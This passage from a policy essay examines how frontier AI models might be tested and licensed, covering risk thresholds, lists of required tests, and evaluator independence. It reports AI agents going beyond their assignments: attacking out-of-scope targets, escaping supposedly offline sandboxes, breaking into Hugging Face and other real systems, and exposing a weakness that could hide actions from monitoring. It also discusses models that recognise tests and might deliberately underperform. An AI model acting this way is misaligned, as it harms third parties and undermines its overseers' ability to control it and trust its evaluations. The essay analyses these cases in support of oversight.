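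In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among Google's best models, would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 92 per cent for people. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

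These rates don't form a trend, because the researchers measured different things. The 83 per cent comes from asking a model directly whether it was being tested, whereas the 13 per cent counts only the times when a model brought this up itself. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the second method probably gives too low a figure.

A model that recognises a test is not necessarily hiding something. Most people who drive carefully when they see a police car also drive safely when there isn't one. But recognition reduces what a developer can conclude from the tests. Suppose a model recognises half of 30,000 tests, and its good behaviour in those is no guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The other 15,000 still give a bound of 1 in 5,000, only twice as high as before.

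That bound is optimistic because it assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical, which they may not be. A scenario in which an AI system has a chance to take over a military network looks artificial, so a model may be most likely to recognise the tests that matter most for the single requirement. The bound could then be accurate for office work but almost useless for estimating the risk of a coup.

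### Asking experts

When engineers have no records, they ask experts to estimate the missing numbers, a method called expert elicitation. It usually has rules to prevent one confident person from dominating. In a Delphi study, for example, experts give estimates separately, see what the others said, and then revise their own.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that AI risk models will at first have to rely heavily on experts' estimates, because many of the harms have no precedent. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses such estimates for nuclear plants. But reactor experts fill gaps in a calculation that otherwise uses data, while AI experts may have to estimate nearly all the inputs.

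SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has built some of the most detailed quantitative models of AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the researchers used threat reports and past cases to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. They then estimated how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would add to each part of that risk, and combined the estimates into a total.

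Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks of one kind a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly loss is $10 million. If experts think a new model would raise the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the estimated loss rises to $24 million, of which $14 million is due to AI.

Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the Delphi study. The researchers also used language models as estimators, and one human expert checked all of the models' answers for implausible ones. This is a small group for such a wide subject, and AI estimates of AI's danger need more checking than one person can do. But the papers show which number came from whom, so another team could replace any that it doubts.

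Cybercrime is also the easier case, because it happens every day. The method needs a figure for the risk without AI, and researchers can find one for ransomware. No comparable data exist for software overthrowing the US government, so experts would have to guess both the risk without AI and how much AI adds to it. Tegmark's 92 per cent failure estimate for controlling superintelligence has a similar weakness, because it relies on assumptions about systems that nobody has built.

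The nuclear record gives some reason to take expert estimates seriously anyway. The NRC notes that early reactor studies used expert judgment to estimate how often accidents would start, and that these estimates turned out to be too high. The worse mistakes were omissions. Analysts treated fires only briefly until one badly damaged controls at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. They also concentrated on reactors at full power until a French study in 1990 found that a shut-down reactor could, in some conditions, be about as risky. AI experts could likewise make sensible estimates for every danger they list but leave out the one that happens.

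Experts' answers are also hard to combine when they differ as much as Ball's and Tegmark's. The two were estimating different events, but if we ignore that and take their figures as 0.01 per cent and 90 per cent, the ordinary average is 45 per cent. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for numbers of very different sizes, is about 1 per cent. An authority that considered even 1 per cent too high would reject the model whichever average the developer used, but an authority with a limit of 5 per cent would approve it if the developer used the geometric mean and reject it if the developer used the ordinary average.

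### How much risk to accept

Tegmark asked for "a good quantitative case" but did not name a risk threshold, meaning the highest probability of the harm that the authority would accept. Someone would have to choose one, because the risk in a quantitative case could still be 1 in 50.

The reactor figure of 1 in 10,000 a year, though an obvious candidate, would mean something different for AI. Core damage can happen without killing anyone, as at Three Mile Island, while the fall of a government would affect everybody in the country. The number of models matters as well. If 40 frontier models each carried a separate yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be about 1 in 250 a year, or roughly 4 per cent over a decade. The aviation engineers handled this by setting a total first and then dividing it. An AI authority could do the same, but it would have to tighten the limit for each model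 as companies launched more of them.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on abilities, because it addresses the harm itself, but that estimates of risk are too unreliable for deciding whether a company may go ahead. It recommends that companies set a risk threshold, use it to work out which abilities would be too dangerous, and then make most decisions by testing for those abilities. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must similarly define levels of risk in terms of what their models can do, and may add numerical estimates.

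This is a sensible way to use uncertain numbers, though it hides the uncertainty without removing it. A rule that no model may succeed in more than 2 per cent of its attacks on a test network is easy to enforce, but its value depends on an estimate of how that 2 per cent relates to a real attack.

### What developers publish

Developers now publish long reports on the dangers of their models, but they usually state their conclusions in words. Anthropic's system cards for its 2026 models, which describe each model's tests and risks, use ratings such as "low". The cards include many numerical test results, but the company uses its judgment to get from those to the overall rating.

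Words leave a lot of room for misunderstanding. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent, though they had all agreed on the wording. A "low" risk could easily mean 1 in 20 to one reader and 1 in a million to another, and that difference would decide whether a model met any serious threshold.

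The FAA also uses simple words for risk, but it defines them with numbers. A "remote" failure has a probability between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per flight hour, and an "extremely remote" one has a probability between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. AI developers could publish a similar scale. Their estimates might be wrong, but readers would at least know what each company was claiming and could compare it with a rival's claim.

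In September 2026, OpenAI published a post calling for formal safety cases before training continues. Because these cases would be made before launch, they could cover some accidents inside the company. That same month, Ball, by then an OpenAI executive, doubted that experts could keep giving robust assurances about frontier systems. The two positions are compatible if a safety case is an honest account of what the company knows, but not if the company must show that the risk is tiny.

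### Whether a weak number is better than none

A number that nobody can check may give false comfort. A developer that needs a result below 1 in 10,000 can keep adjusting its assumptions until it gets one, and officials may find it hard to object to any single change. Once a figure is official, people will also argue over it for their own reasons. Travers reported that at a 1999 workshop on the reactor goals, the consumer group Public Citizen feared that new goals would become an excuse to relax the rules, while industry representatives feared that promoting the lesser figures to full goals would create a much stricter standard.

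Yet leaving out the number doesn't remove the guesswork, because a company that launches a model and a regulator that approves it have still decided that the risk is small enough. Writing down 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1 lets a critic point out that the steps aren't independent, which nobody could do with the word "low". A rough risk model can also show where to spend money, even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong by a factor of ten. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* suggests that if a cyberattack nearly always fails at one stage, testers should watch for an AI model that gets people through it.

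A weak risk estimate is better than none, provided that approval doesn't depend on it alone. Reactor and aviation regulators take the same view, even though they have far better data. They ask for a range and the assumptions behind it, and they keep safety margins, backups and design rules that apply whatever the estimate is. For a frontier model, such rules might require the company to have a shutdown method that doesn't rely on the model, or a second safeguard in case the first fails.

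This changes what the single requirement can reasonably mean. If the authority required developers to show that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, they could perhaps do so for a weak model but not for one capable of the harm, so the rule would in effect ban the strongest models. If it accepted any calculation, the rule would be a formality. A middle course would be to reject a case that used unrepresentative tests, treated linked steps as independent or left out an obvious danger, and to approve one that had dealt with such problems. The authority would then be judging the quality of the evidence, with the number as one part of it.

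Ball might accept some of this. He told Tegmark that, depending on the specifics, he would be open to working out what guarantees AI companies should be able to give about tests of their models.

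## Which safety tests should be required

When Tegmark proposed the single requirement, he put off deciding what else should be on the list. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have written their own lists, and so has Anthropic. Most agree on a few catastrophic dangers, but they differ widely on the rest.

### Six lists compared

In the debate Shapira hosted, Tegmark said a company might have to show that its model would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons, escape control or cause the overthrow of the US government.

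The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation", which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess these four and look for others. The code's examples of other risks include harm to privacy, mental health, the environment and "non-human welfare".

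*California SB 53* (2025) has a shorter list. It covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with one of the same four kinds of weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Because of that last condition, if a person directs a model to attack a power grid, the attack may fall outside the definition however many people it kills.

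Anthropic's draft bill would let a court block a model because of the danger of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control, according to Baker Botts. The framework behind the bill (Anthropic, 2026) would also require developers to test whether a model can automate research that could make those three dangers worse, but a court apparently couldn't block a launch because of that ability.

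The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". A developer that refused to take part could not launch its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but a bad test result would not stop a launch.

| List | Harms it names | What the developer must do |
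|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's examples | Help with biological weapons; loss of control; overthrow of the US government | Convince independent experts before launch |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; other serious risks it finds | Assess the risks and reduce them to a level it has defined as acceptable |
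| California SB 53 | Expert help with the same four kinds of weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Publish a summary of its assessments by launch |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Biological weapons; cyberattack; escape from control | Test the model, publish reports and accept outside reviews |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control; use as a weapon by an adversary; threats to critical infrastructure; scheming; erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets | Take part in federal testing, with no pass mark |
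| China's standard | 31 kinds of risk, mostly in what a model writes | Meet numerical pass marks |

Every list except China's includes loss of control. Only Tegmark's and China's include the overthrow of a government, and China's standard is about speech rather than a takeover by AI.

### China's question bank

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation, is China's current national standard for services that generate text, images or other content for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks, the first of which is "incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system".

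Eight of the risks concern "socialist core values" and range from harming the national image to promoting terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and 12 cover business misconduct and violations of other people's rights, such as copyright and privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information. None of the items mentions biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, though a general item on illegal content could cover instructions for a weapon.

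Under the standard, the company tests for these risks with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it updates at least once a month. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two more banks of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses to answer. It should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The 90 per cent pass mark is in the main text of the standard, while the refusal marks and bank sizes are in an appendix "for reference".

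The standard is formally a recommended one, according to a catalogue entry for the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), but it supports a compulsory process. Under rules from 2023, a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China any service that could shape public opinion, and in practice it waits for the regulator to accept the filing before a full public launch. Hundreds of services have completed this process, so numerical tests before launch are workable for a large industry. However, the standard's American translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

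The limit on refusals is a good idea because it discourages developers from making a model safe by making it useless. But the questions a model must answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Developers therefore can't avoid political trouble by having a model refuse these questions, and have to make sure its answers are acceptable.

A model can also meet the pass marks while failing every question about one danger. Suppose 50 of 2,000 questions concern one risk, and a model gives a harmful answer to all 50 but is otherwise perfect. It scores 97.5 per cent and passes easily. If 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse concern the same risk, and it answers those 20 but refuses the rest, it scores 96 per cent and passes again. Such a gap might be tolerable for rude answers, but not for help with a biological weapon. An American authority could borrow the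 regular updates and the limit on refusals, but it would need a separate pass mark for each catastrophic danger.

### Four criteria

A test should be compulsory only if it meets four conditions:

- **The harm is severe and hard to reverse.** Anthropic chose its risks on this basis and also asked whether frontier models could plausibly cause them soon.
- **The model itself is an important cause.** SB 53 applies a version of this rule when it excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere.
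- **The test predicts how the model will behave in use.** The EU code calls this "external validity" and suggests that developers document how the test differs from the real world.
- **The result could change the decision.** If the authority would approve the model whatever the score, the test only adds delay.

The overthrow of a government easily meets the first condition, but nobody can test for it directly, and whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on the country's army and institutions. It makes more sense as a reason to test for hacking and loss of control than as a separate test.

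The third condition is the hardest to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal rules, including tests for severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The objection is fair for tests of loss of control, but researchers have made more progress on tests for biology and hacking risks.

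### Help with biological weapons

Models already beat specialists on some written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8 per cent of difficult questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities.

The research group Active Site then tested whether AI helps beginners do the practical work. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks. About half had AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

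The trial is good evidence that a model can score high on written tests without turning beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help, because with so few successes it would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They also tested novices, not trained biologists, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

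An authority could not demand a trial like this before every launch, because it takes months and a frontier model may be out of date by the time the results appear. It could pay for one every year or so and check whether scores on written tests predict success in the laboratory, much as medical researchers check whether a surrogate endpoint predicts how patients fare. For each new model, it would then rely on written tests and on independent evaluators who try to get past the safeguards.

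### Cyberattack and loss of control

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

This is a better test than a set of questions about hacking, because the model has to combine a long series of actions. But the simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result therefore shows a danger to poorly defended companies, but is weak evidence of whether the model could break into a military network. The result could still change a launch decision. Since the same skill helps defenders find weaknesses, an authority might limit the first release to them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

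The institute later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3 per cent.

That test measured what the model chose to do, so it bears on loss of control as well as hacking. The result is hard to interpret because Astra can often detect that it is being tested. If it detected that the targets were fake, it might have behaved better with real ones. Otherwise, its behavior in nearly a third of runs is alarming. After the Hugging Face attack, the authority should not assume that Astra detected the fake targets.

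The list should include tests for loss of control, even though they are poor, because the possible harm is so great and the results can affect what a developer allows a model to do. It should include deception of testers under the same heading, because a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly could make every other result misleading. The EU code's definition of deception covers this behavior.

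### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. The donations are stronger evidence than survey answers would be, because people gave up something they valued.

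However, the study doesn't show that a chatbot could decide an election. Voters hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns, and both parties could use the same model. Many people would also refuse to have a long conversation with a political chatbot.

It is also unclear how an authority should respond to a high persuasion score, because a model that can persuade someone to donate could also persuade a patient to quit smoking. Developers should have to measure persuasion and publish the results, but a model should not fail for a high score alone. Testing whether the model will agree to run a secret political campaign would be more useful, though campaigners who were refused could switch to an older open-weight model.

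### Harms that other laws handle better

| Harm | Severe and hard to reverse | Caused by the model | Test predicts use | Could change the decision | Required test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological help | Yes | Yes, if it adds to public sources | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Yes, by limiting access | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
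| Persuasion | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Measure and publish |
| Deception of users | Usually not | Yes | Fairly well | Sometimes | No |
| Harm to children | Yes, for the child | Partly | Fairly well | Yes | No, use a separate law |
| Job loss | Sometimes | Partly | No | Only by penalizing usefulness | No |

Deception of users matters, but consumer law already covers much of it. If a model misleads a customer about the price of a flight, the customer can complain and get a refund.

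Harm to children is the hardest risk to leave out of the required tests. A child's death is irreversible, and evaluators can test how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager more realistically than they can test for an AI takeover. But the danger also depends on the service's age checks, its parental controls and how long it encourages children to keep talking. Many companies build chatbots for children on models that are no longer at the frontier, which a rule for new frontier models would not cover. A separate law could cover every such service. Some American states were considering laws on companion chatbots in 2025 (ZwillGen, 2025), and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would leave child safety to the states. China's standard also protects minors mainly through rules for the service, such as limits that parents can set on its use.

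Job loss is the weakest candidate for a required test. Employers decide whether to replace workers, and no test before launch could predict thousands of their decisions. A better model would also tend to score worse, because employers could use it for more jobs. Ball thought even a prediction of 5 million lost jobs over ten years was optimistic, since the American economy normally creates and destroys millions of jobs every year.

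### Whether the list would stay short

Ball doubts that a regulator could ignore job losses for long. He told Tegmark that an authority over something as general as AI would need either very broad or very narrow powers, and that democratic politics would probably make them broad. He said industries threatened by AI could then use the rules as a "cudgel", and he expected a requirement that models not cause job loss.

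Ball expected a new model to pass his imagined Supreme Court vote on takeover easily. He contrasted this with a vote by union representatives and other interested groups on whether the model would help the economy, eliminate jobs or be dangerous. He thought those groups might block a future GPT-7 that did a lot of good, because it would also displace workers.

The thought experiment changes both the voters and the question, and the question probably matters more. If the justices were asked whether GPT-7 would put anyone out of work, they would have to say yes. A union panel that could vote only on the risk of AI takeover would find it much harder to block the model to protect jobs, and a court could overrule the panel if it tried.

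Tegmark agreed that this could happen and proposed the single requirement moments later. But his description of who supports restrictions also supports Ball's argument. He said Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was worried about losing control of AI, while people from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders feared that workers would have to live on handouts. Some members of such a broad coalition would probably ask for a rule on jobs once the first requirement became law.

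One bill already does something close to what Ball predicted. Hawley and Blumenthal put the erosion of "healthy labor markets" on their bill's list in September 2025, two months before the debate. Their programme would only collect evidence at first, but Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicts that it would "morph into an active regulatory effort". The bill allows for this by requiring the energy secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days.

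The bill's definition of loss of control could also expand without any change to the list. It includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which, read literally, covers a bank's customer service chatbot that writes someone a poem.

Other lists have become narrower. SB 53 was "much narrower than its predecessor", a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But during drafting, legislators expanded the range of disasters it covered. An earlier version counted disasters that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators later lowered the number to 50.

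An early draft of the FRONTIER Act also covered workforce training, fraud and the energy use of data centres, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. This shows how easily an AI bill can expand to other issues, though adding a training programme to a bill is very different from adding a test that can stop a launch.

### How other regulators' powers grew

The history of other regulators partly supports Ball. The FDA's responsibilities have grown enormously, but Congress made many of the largest additions. In 1976, for example, it gave the agency much stronger powers over medical devices. The FDA tried to regulate tobacco on its own authority in 1996, but the Supreme Court stopped it in 2000. The agency gained that power only when Congress passed a law in 2009.

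Broad wording gives officials more discretion. The Clean Air Act defines an air pollutant so generally that the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the term included greenhouse gases, although Congress wrote the law mainly to address other pollution. The ruling may have been good for the climate, but it shows how a regulator's work can expand without a new vote in Congress.

Hospital regulation is better evidence for Ball's fear of existing interests. Many American states make a company prove that a community needs a new hospital before it can build one, and existing hospitals can often object. Lawmakers intended these rules to control costs, but the rules also let existing hospitals obstruct competitors. Asking whether the public needs a new AI model would encourage companies that might lose business to it to do the same.

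Each item on a list can also become more demanding, even if the list doesn't grow. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to write a "detailed statement" on the environmental effects of major projects. By the 2010s, the final statements averaged more than 600 pages and the process took about four and a half years, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

### Keeping the list closed

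The best way to keep testing requirements from growing is to list the harms in the statute and not let officials add to them. SB 53 comes close. California's technology department must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but not which harms. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would similarly require Congress to approve any new definition of the AI systems it covers.

Under a closed list, the authority may have no power to act on a model that poses a danger Congress did not foresee. Tegmark's thalidomide example illustrates this problem. Congress could partly address it by making developers report a wider range of problems than the authority can use to reject a model. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would require reports of some incidents that hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer. Officials could use such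 reports to ask Congress for a new test.

The Hawley-Blumenthal programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An end date would make lawmakers reconsider a list of tests that had become too long. But it would give every interest group a date to prepare for, and a divided Congress might let useful tests lapse. Time limits on each review would do more than an end date to stop the tests from becoming slower.

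None of this can stop a future Congress from adding job loss to the list, so Ball's worry remains. But officials have intervened even without a list. The June order against Anthropic created a "de facto licensing regime", according to LawAI, a legal research institute that wants Congress to replace such improvised decisions with legislation. With a short statutory list, Anthropic would have known in advance which tests its models had to pass.

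### A short list in practice

A first law could require three tests, each with its own pass mark:

1. **Biological weapons.** Can someone with scientific training get substantially more help from the model than from public sources? If so, the developer must show that its safeguards withstand independent attempts to get past them. Evaluators should test an open-weight model without safeguards, because users can remove them.
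2. **Cyberattack.** Can the model take over a realistic network that people are defending? If so, only vetted defenders should get those abilities at first.
3. **Loss of control.** Does the model attack targets outside its assignment, resist shutdown or deceive its testers? If so, the developer must correct the behaviour or show that other controls would contain it.

The second and third tests would provide much of the evidence for the single requirement, because a model that overthrew a government on its own would probably need to hack well and disobey its operators. These two tests would not cover a coup by people using an obedient model.

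Suppose a developer submits a model that will run only on its own servers. Independent evaluators try 400 times to get past the biological safeguards and succeed twice. The model takes over an undefended network in 4 of 10 attempts but never a defended one. It stays within its assignment in 1,000 simulated tasks, though it seems to identify half of them as tests. It is twice as persuasive as professional canvassers, and the developer expects it to replace 200,000 call-centre workers.

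The model fails the biological test because one success could be enough for an attacker. The developer strengthens the safeguards, and evaluators then fail to get past them in 400 new attempts. The model passes the cyber test, but the authority asks for more attempts because ten are too few to rule out an occasional success. The control results are encouraging but weak, so the developer must also show that it can shut the model down without the model's cooperation. The developer publishes the persuasion score. The authority does not consider the 200,000 jobs in its decision, though Congress could still pay to retrain the workers.

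## Who would decide, when, and with what powers

Tegmark's rule would apply when a company wants to launch a model. But in the best-documented accidents of 2026, the models were still in training or testing inside the companies that built them.

### Accidents before launch

The July attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability. AI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring approval before launch would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, also took part, but it ran with weaker safeguards than customers get, so approving the customer version would not have prevented its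 involvement.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into the third organisation's systems but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

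A launch rule would have covered the public versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 but not the research model. It would probably have missed the problem even in those two, because Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. The rule could also make such accidents more common by requiring more tests of dangerous abilities.

In September an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. It sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that a human reviewer acknowledged the alarm within three minutes. But the run did not stop automatically, and nobody stopped it by hand for more than two hours. OpenAI abandoned that model's training, so a rule requiring approval before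 launch would never have applied to it.

That month OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, though they apparently exposed no private information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

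### Checks before training and internal use

Before a model exists to be tested, an authority can inspect the place where a company will train it, just as federal inspectors visit laboratories that hold dangerous germs. It could set off a false alarm and see whether the training run stops. It could also ask outside specialists to try to get out of an environment the company describes as sealed. OpenAI did something similar during its September pause, using its own agents, and found previously unknown flaws before it resumed training on 1 October.

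Inspection alone might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI's security team examined the affected system a few days earlier, made repairs and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders of the July repair did not grasp the significance. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, an authority would have had about six weeks to ask questions, though it might also have missed the danger.

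Developers can object that they start many experiments and can't wait for an official to approve each one. The best way to meet this objection is to give the company a permit for its training and testing facilities and require separate approval only for a few kinds of work, which could include testing how well the most capable models can hack with their safeguards reduced. Drug law also applies during development, starting before the first human trial.

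Congress is beginning to consider the internal use of AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked FRONTIER Act that would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. The bill's Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

A check at launch would still be useful, because a company's ability to contain a model doesn't show that outsiders can safely have it. Even perfect laboratory security wouldn't prevent a customer from getting a released model's help with a biological weapon, and a developer can't take back an open-weight model after publishing it.

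### Who is able to judge

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House.

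CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan in October to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. Critics fear that politicians could change or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could be right, but protection from the president matters more for an authority that approves products, because if the White House could overrule the testers, a company could lobby it instead of fixing its model.

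The UK AI Security Institute is better equipped. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested leading models before release, sometimes without their safeguards. But it also relies on companies to agree to give it access, can't block a launch, and sits in a government department that wants to attract AI investment.

Private evaluators have some of the best specialists, but the developer usually sets the terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their investigation of the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the third from Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had asked for the investigation and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how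 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates leave out the warning signs in May and most of the week in which the agents attacked OpenAI's own network.

METR and Redwood's work still had value under these terms. They could publish a 91-page report, and they said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But METR wants investigators to have much more access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would be able to run every model involved, see complete records of what the models did, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. An authority would need a legal right to all of this, because a developer could refuse access to a volunteer investigator.

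The approving body would also need the power to check that developers have fixed safety weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood disclosed new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

| | Resources | Access to models | Independence |
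|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | $10 million a year | By voluntary agreement | Government body under growing White House influence |
| UK institute | Roughly $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff | By voluntary agreement | Government body in a department that also promotes AI |
| Private evaluators | Small specialist teams | On terms agreed with each developer | Outside the company, but often reliant on it for access or computing |

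An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Under the September accord, companies will hire their own external auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from the developers it works with.

There is good evidence that auditors report more accurately when they are independent of the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment, economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and subjected them to spot checks. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to record a false pass, and that the factories polluted less. An AI authority could assign evaluators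 in the same way, though the choice would be much less random because there are so few qualified teams.

### What happened at Boeing

The FAA lets aircraft makers do part of their own certification. Boeing, for example, pays the employees who check its designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff to do all this work itself.

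The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of regulators approving a product they don't fully understand. Boeing added software that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

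A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Some Boeing employees acted for the agency, and 39 per cent of those who answered a 2016 company survey said they felt undue pressure. Congress later tightened the FAA's control over these employees.

Delegation alone did not cause the crashes, and flying has become much safer over the decades it has been in use. The FAA could also draw on long experience with aircraft. An AI authority that relied on a developer's own tests would be less able to notice what the developer had left out. It could accept the company's routine results but repeat the tests for catastrophic dangers itself, including after any change that made the model more capable.

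### Capture by industry

Economists say that an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. This can happen without bribes, because officials may hope for a job at a company they supervise, rely on it for information, or come to share its view of what is reasonable.

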